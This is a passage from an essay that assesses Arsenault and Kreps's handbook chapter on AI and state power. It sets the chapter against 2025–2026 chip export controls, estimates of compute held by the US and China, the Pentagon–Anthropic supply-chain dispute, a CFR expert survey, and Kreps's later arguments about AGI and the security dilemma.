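Bode also identifies three newer lines of work. One treats technology as a product of social and political choices. Another, which Ding's technoglobalism fits well, criticises the idea of an AI arms race because it can hide chances to cooperate. The third brings in technology companies and the global South, and includes work like Srivastava and Bullock's. Companies influence AI governance openly when governments invite them to summits and advisory boards. Bode argues that they also influence it less visibly, because without effective international rules the people who design and use AI set its standards in practice. Scholars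 who treat AI as a neutral tool will tend to overlook this less visible influence.

In her 2023 review, Arsenault also wanted the book's section on constructivism, the study of how ideas and norms shape world politics, to include more about local history and how technology and society change each other. So the chapter may not reflect everything Arsenault and Kreps thought about AI. The handbook also has separate chapters on the balance of power and the global South, so they may have had little reason to cover those subjects in depth.

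Srivastava and Bullock's essay is the only scholarly work known to cite the chapter. There are probably others, since web searches easily miss citations of handbook chapters. The essay isn't fully independent evidence of interest in the chapter, because Bullock edited the handbook's section on international politics and the essay cites four of that section's seven chapters. Kevin Macnish's review assessed the handbook as a whole, so it shouldn't be read as a verdict on this chapter.

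The chapter's absence from the forum and Bode's article means fairly little, because both appeared within months of the printed handbook. Bode was still consulting sources in June 2024, though, two months after the hardback came out. The forum lists Kreps's article on AI-generated text, so its contributors knew her work.

The chapter more likely lacks citations because scholars can get the idea of AI as an enabling technology from Horowitz's 2018 article. The idea is also now common. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026), a preprint posted in May, likewise treats AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a single new weapon. It argues that rivalry over AI increasingly depends on who controls semiconductors and data centres, and on how well institutions adopt the technology.

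## The claims against events of 2025 and 2026

If AI mainly strengthens states that are already powerful, the leaders in AI should be the states that started with the most chips, money and skilled institutions. The claim would look weaker if AI let poor or small actors match strong ones, or gave an actor a capability that its earlier strengths don't explain. This is a stricter test than whether governments find AI useful, which hardly anyone disputes.

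### Chip controls and the compute gap

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though its policy has sometimes shifted. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

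The controls left a large gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy American chips could still rent them in a data centre abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of a chip's power. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, which is small for a modern AI data centre. Operators can't avoid the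 threshold by spreading the work over several linked sites.

Under the rule, officials will judge licence applications case by case. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies don't need a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies don't need these licences if they meet certain reporting conditions. Countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States.

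The gap in compute that these controls protect is large. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compare Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They counted the Huawei campus's cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power its servers could draw, and estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. They put the campus at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2. The uncertainty is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2.

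The gap looks smaller by other measures. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports an estimate by Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering that China has 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46%. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States. These figures probably don't contradict Epoch's, because they seem to include ordinary data centres as well as those built for AI. Chinese chips are also weaker, with Nvidia's B200 doing about three times the work of Huawei's 910C by Cottier and Bye's figures. The gap in investment is closer to the one Epoch reports. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* puts investment in China's AI build-out at 15 to 20% of the American level.

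Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, with 2.8 million forecast by the end of 2027. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. If Chinese companies own about 5% of that, they may be renting roughly as much AI compute as they own. This comparison is rough because it mixes sources and dates, but it suggests that the November rule could hurt Chinese developers a great deal if the Bureau refuses most licences.

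Most of this supports the enabling claim. The United States, which has the richest technology companies, leads in compute, and its government is using that lead to hold back China. The Bureau's reasons for the rule also fit the claim, because it fears that advanced models will help rivals with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, all of which governments pursued long before modern AI.

But Chinese developers have done much better than their share of compute would predict. Everlyn and colleagues place China "at the frontier of the global model race", citing the openly released models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Even if that is a little generous, a country with a twentieth of the compute wouldn't be close if compute were all that mattered. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure also helps these models reach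 users. Still, China was already the second-strongest power, with plenty of engineers and electricity, so its success is not a case of AI strengthening a weak state.

Smaller countries are a better test, and most of them are struggling. *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?* collects short essays by Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek on AI and state power in 2026. In hers, Sarah Godek of the Stimson Center, a think tank, argues that most governments can't afford their own data centres and will have to rely on American or Chinese ones, which gives the two superpowers more leverage over them. Even the United Arab Emirates and South Korea depend mostly on American companies for their "sovereign" AI. Taiwan is a partial exception because of its chip industry, but it built that industry over decades, so its importance comes from earlier strength.

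Ukraine is the strongest counterexample. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, notes that it has used AI in drones and other weapons to analyse intelligence, recognise targets and strike them. This has presumably helped Ukraine hold off a stronger state, but it has not made Ukraine the stronger of the two. Lonergan also stresses that the effects of military AI depend heavily on how armed forces organise themselves. Ukraine's army is fighting for survival, which gives it unusually good reasons to reorganise quickly.

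### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The compute that makes the United States strong mostly belongs to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The American government can use export controls to restrict where such companies sell. A dispute in 2026 tested whether it can also tell an AI company what its product must do.

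In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required all military AI contracts to permit "any lawful purpose". Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop two conditions ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. On 27 February the administration declared the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its products. The Pentagon formally notified the company on 5 March, as reported in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The government normally uses this label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries. Anthropic's executives warned that the label could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year, according to KFGO.

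The military could not stop using Claude overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth said it would stop "immediately" but also allowed six months for the change. The armed forces were reportedly using the model to process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran. The administration had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel Anthropic to cooperate. These positions are hard to reconcile, since a government has little reason to compel a supplier whose product it considers dangerous.

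Anthropic filed two lawsuits over the government's "supply chain risk" label on 9 March, alleging illegal retaliation for its position on AI safety (OPB, *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, 2026). It filed two because the government had also applied the label under a second, broader law, which could lead to a ban across the civilian government (Carrier Management, 2026). In August a federal judge in California found the label "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting. Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

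A private company could bargain with the world's strongest military over how it fights, which is awkward for a state-centric account. An arms manufacturer rarely has much say in how an army uses a missile after delivery. Weymouth, a political economist at Georgetown University, argues that governments now depend on a handful of companies for chips, compute and frontier models that they don't control. He expects governments to respond by stretching national security powers well beyond their original purpose, as he thinks the administration did here.

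A defender of the state-centric view could reasonably point out that the government punished Anthropic severely and began moving its work to other suppliers. If those suppliers accept the government's terms, one company's refusal only delays the government. But this argument depends on competition between suppliers. If a single company were far ahead of the rest, the Pentagon would have to accept that company's conditions, take control of it, or fight with worse tools.

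The dispute weakens the claim that AI enables states less, because the American military needed six months to stop using Claude, which shows that it was gaining something from it. But a company had helped set the terms of that use. The state also didn't behave as the single actor that structural realism assumes, since the Pentagon and a federal judge disagreed about what the state was allowed to do.

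### Expert forecasts for 2035

For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published on 30 July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed more than 350 people from around the world with knowledge of fields such as AI, security and law. Respondents used sliders from 0 to 100 to predict how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be in 2035, and how coherent its governance would be.

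Respondents split almost evenly on the first question, with 46% expecting two or three actors to have this ability and 54% expecting it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60. They agreed much more on governance, where over 80% gave a score below 50 and the median was 29.

The Council also asked which events would change these forecasts. More than 60% thought that a government takeover of a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate capabilities, and 53% thought the same of a conflict between the United States and China. More than 65% thought that a major open model would spread capabilities, and a similar share thought the same of a "Global South compute coalition", in which developing countries would presumably pool their resources. That coalition is the closest the main findings come to alliances, and they don't show whether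 experts expect AI to strengthen NATO, for example, or to push smaller states towards Washington or Beijing.

The split suggests that the enabling claim is not obviously right. If dozens of states and groups can build frontier AI by 2035, earlier strength will matter less than it does now, at least for building it. But the survey can't settle the question, because its categories leave out the plausible case of eight or ten capable actors, and it is unclear whether "actor" means a country or a company. Today's frontier looks concentrated if one counts countries, but much less so if one counts companies.

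AI has become much more capable since Arsenault and Kreps wrote the chapter, probably mostly before ChatGPT. By March 2026, according to Lonergan, the American military was reportedly using a commercial language model to help produce thousands of targeting recommendations in a war. This supports critics who thought the chapter underestimated how much AI would change, but not those who expected weaker states to gain most, because the American military was already the strongest in the world.

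### Kreps's later arguments

In late 2025, Kreps's own view of who gains was fairly close to the enabling claim. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Affairs Expert Webinar* (2025), she described a "compute divide" that could entrench inequality between and within countries. She said that only the United States and China could generally afford the hundreds of billions of dollars that leadership requires. She also described a second race, among companies, for the same scarce chips.

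Kreps saw reason for doubt in DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a strong model at what she thought was a fraction of the American cost, partly by learning from what American companies had already done. Building models this way might let states and companies outside the two leading countries compete. It also made her question how well export controls work, since governments can regulate hardware much more easily than engineering skill. She added that chips and data centres would still be scarce, and the 2026 estimates of compute suggest she was right.

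Two of her examples concern the difficulty of turning AI into power. That summer she had interviewed NATO officers who all used AI differently. Five told her they used different confidence thresholds for accepting a system's output, which she thought undermined unity of command. Near her home in Ithaca, New York, a company wanted to turn a disused coal plant into a data centre. The proposal drew seven pages of public comments, none in favour, and the decision lay partly with a small local board. China can override such opposition, so she thought electricity was a bigger bottleneck for the United States than for China.

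In her September 2025 paper for the Perry World House collection, Kreps makes the bolder argument that the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got, is a greater danger than the race to build it. Many people fear that this race will make war more likely. Kreps defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields.

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, an idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When one state arms to protect itself, others can't be sure it is acting defensively, so they assume the worst and arm as well. Each may fear that waiting means facing a stronger enemy later. Kreps thinks AI makes this worse because so much of the progress is hidden in code and private data centres. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about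 each other's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

A faster transition would shorten the uncertain period. Kreps argues that AGI could then help by forecasting how a crisis might develop. Before imposing a blockade, for instance, a government could use it to estimate the effect on the other side's domestic politics and the risk of escalation. If rival governments used systems with similar assumptions, they would be less likely to misread each other. She proposes separate systems that follow shared protocols and considers a single AGI under the United Nations implausible.

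All this assumes moderate transparency, meaning that governments can see roughly how capable their rivals' systems are, for example through published test results or the amount of compute they use. Kreps admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it is open while its rival hides its progress, and that China might prefer secrecy. She answers that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake, so they could open up in small, verifiable steps.

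The strongest objection is that a race destroys the transparency her argument depends on. Miles Brundage, Kreps's former co-author, argues in the same collection that competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. He points out that AI companies used to hold back some new models for many months, whereas outside testers now get days or weeks. The three leading companies also state in their own policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. The collection's editors, who include Horowitz, identify the effect of competition on transparency as one of the main questions behind the disagreement.

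Brundage seems to have the stronger argument here. A government that believes it is close to a decisive lead has more reason to hide its progress, and its rivals have more reason to attack before it gains that lead. Better forecasts might not help either, because a state that can predict its enemy's next move would probably keep the prediction to itself. Some wars also begin because two governments want the same territory, even though they understand each other.

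The evidence from 2026 supports Kreps more on one point. Cottier and Bye estimated the compute at a major Chinese site from satellite images and public documents, so outsiders can observe at least one of the signals she relies on. But the top of their range was almost four times the bottom, and Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. Compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, as the Chinese models show. Kreps's estimate that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away already looks too long to many people. If it is, there is less time to gain by racing and less to build the shared protocols she wants.

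The paper differs from the chapter's known position mainly in attributing larger effects to AI. A system that changed how rival governments understand each other in a crisis would transform politics considerably, which is in tension with scepticism about transformation. However, the paper concerns a hypothetical future technology, while the chapter presumably dealt mostly with the AI of its day. Kreps also still describes AI as improving what governments already do. Her AGI would help leaders prepare for a crisis much as the chapter's trade adviser helps negotiators prepare for talks, though with far more at stake. The paper gives companies a larger role than a state-centric account would, because Kreps worries that their decisions could set off an escalation that no government intended.
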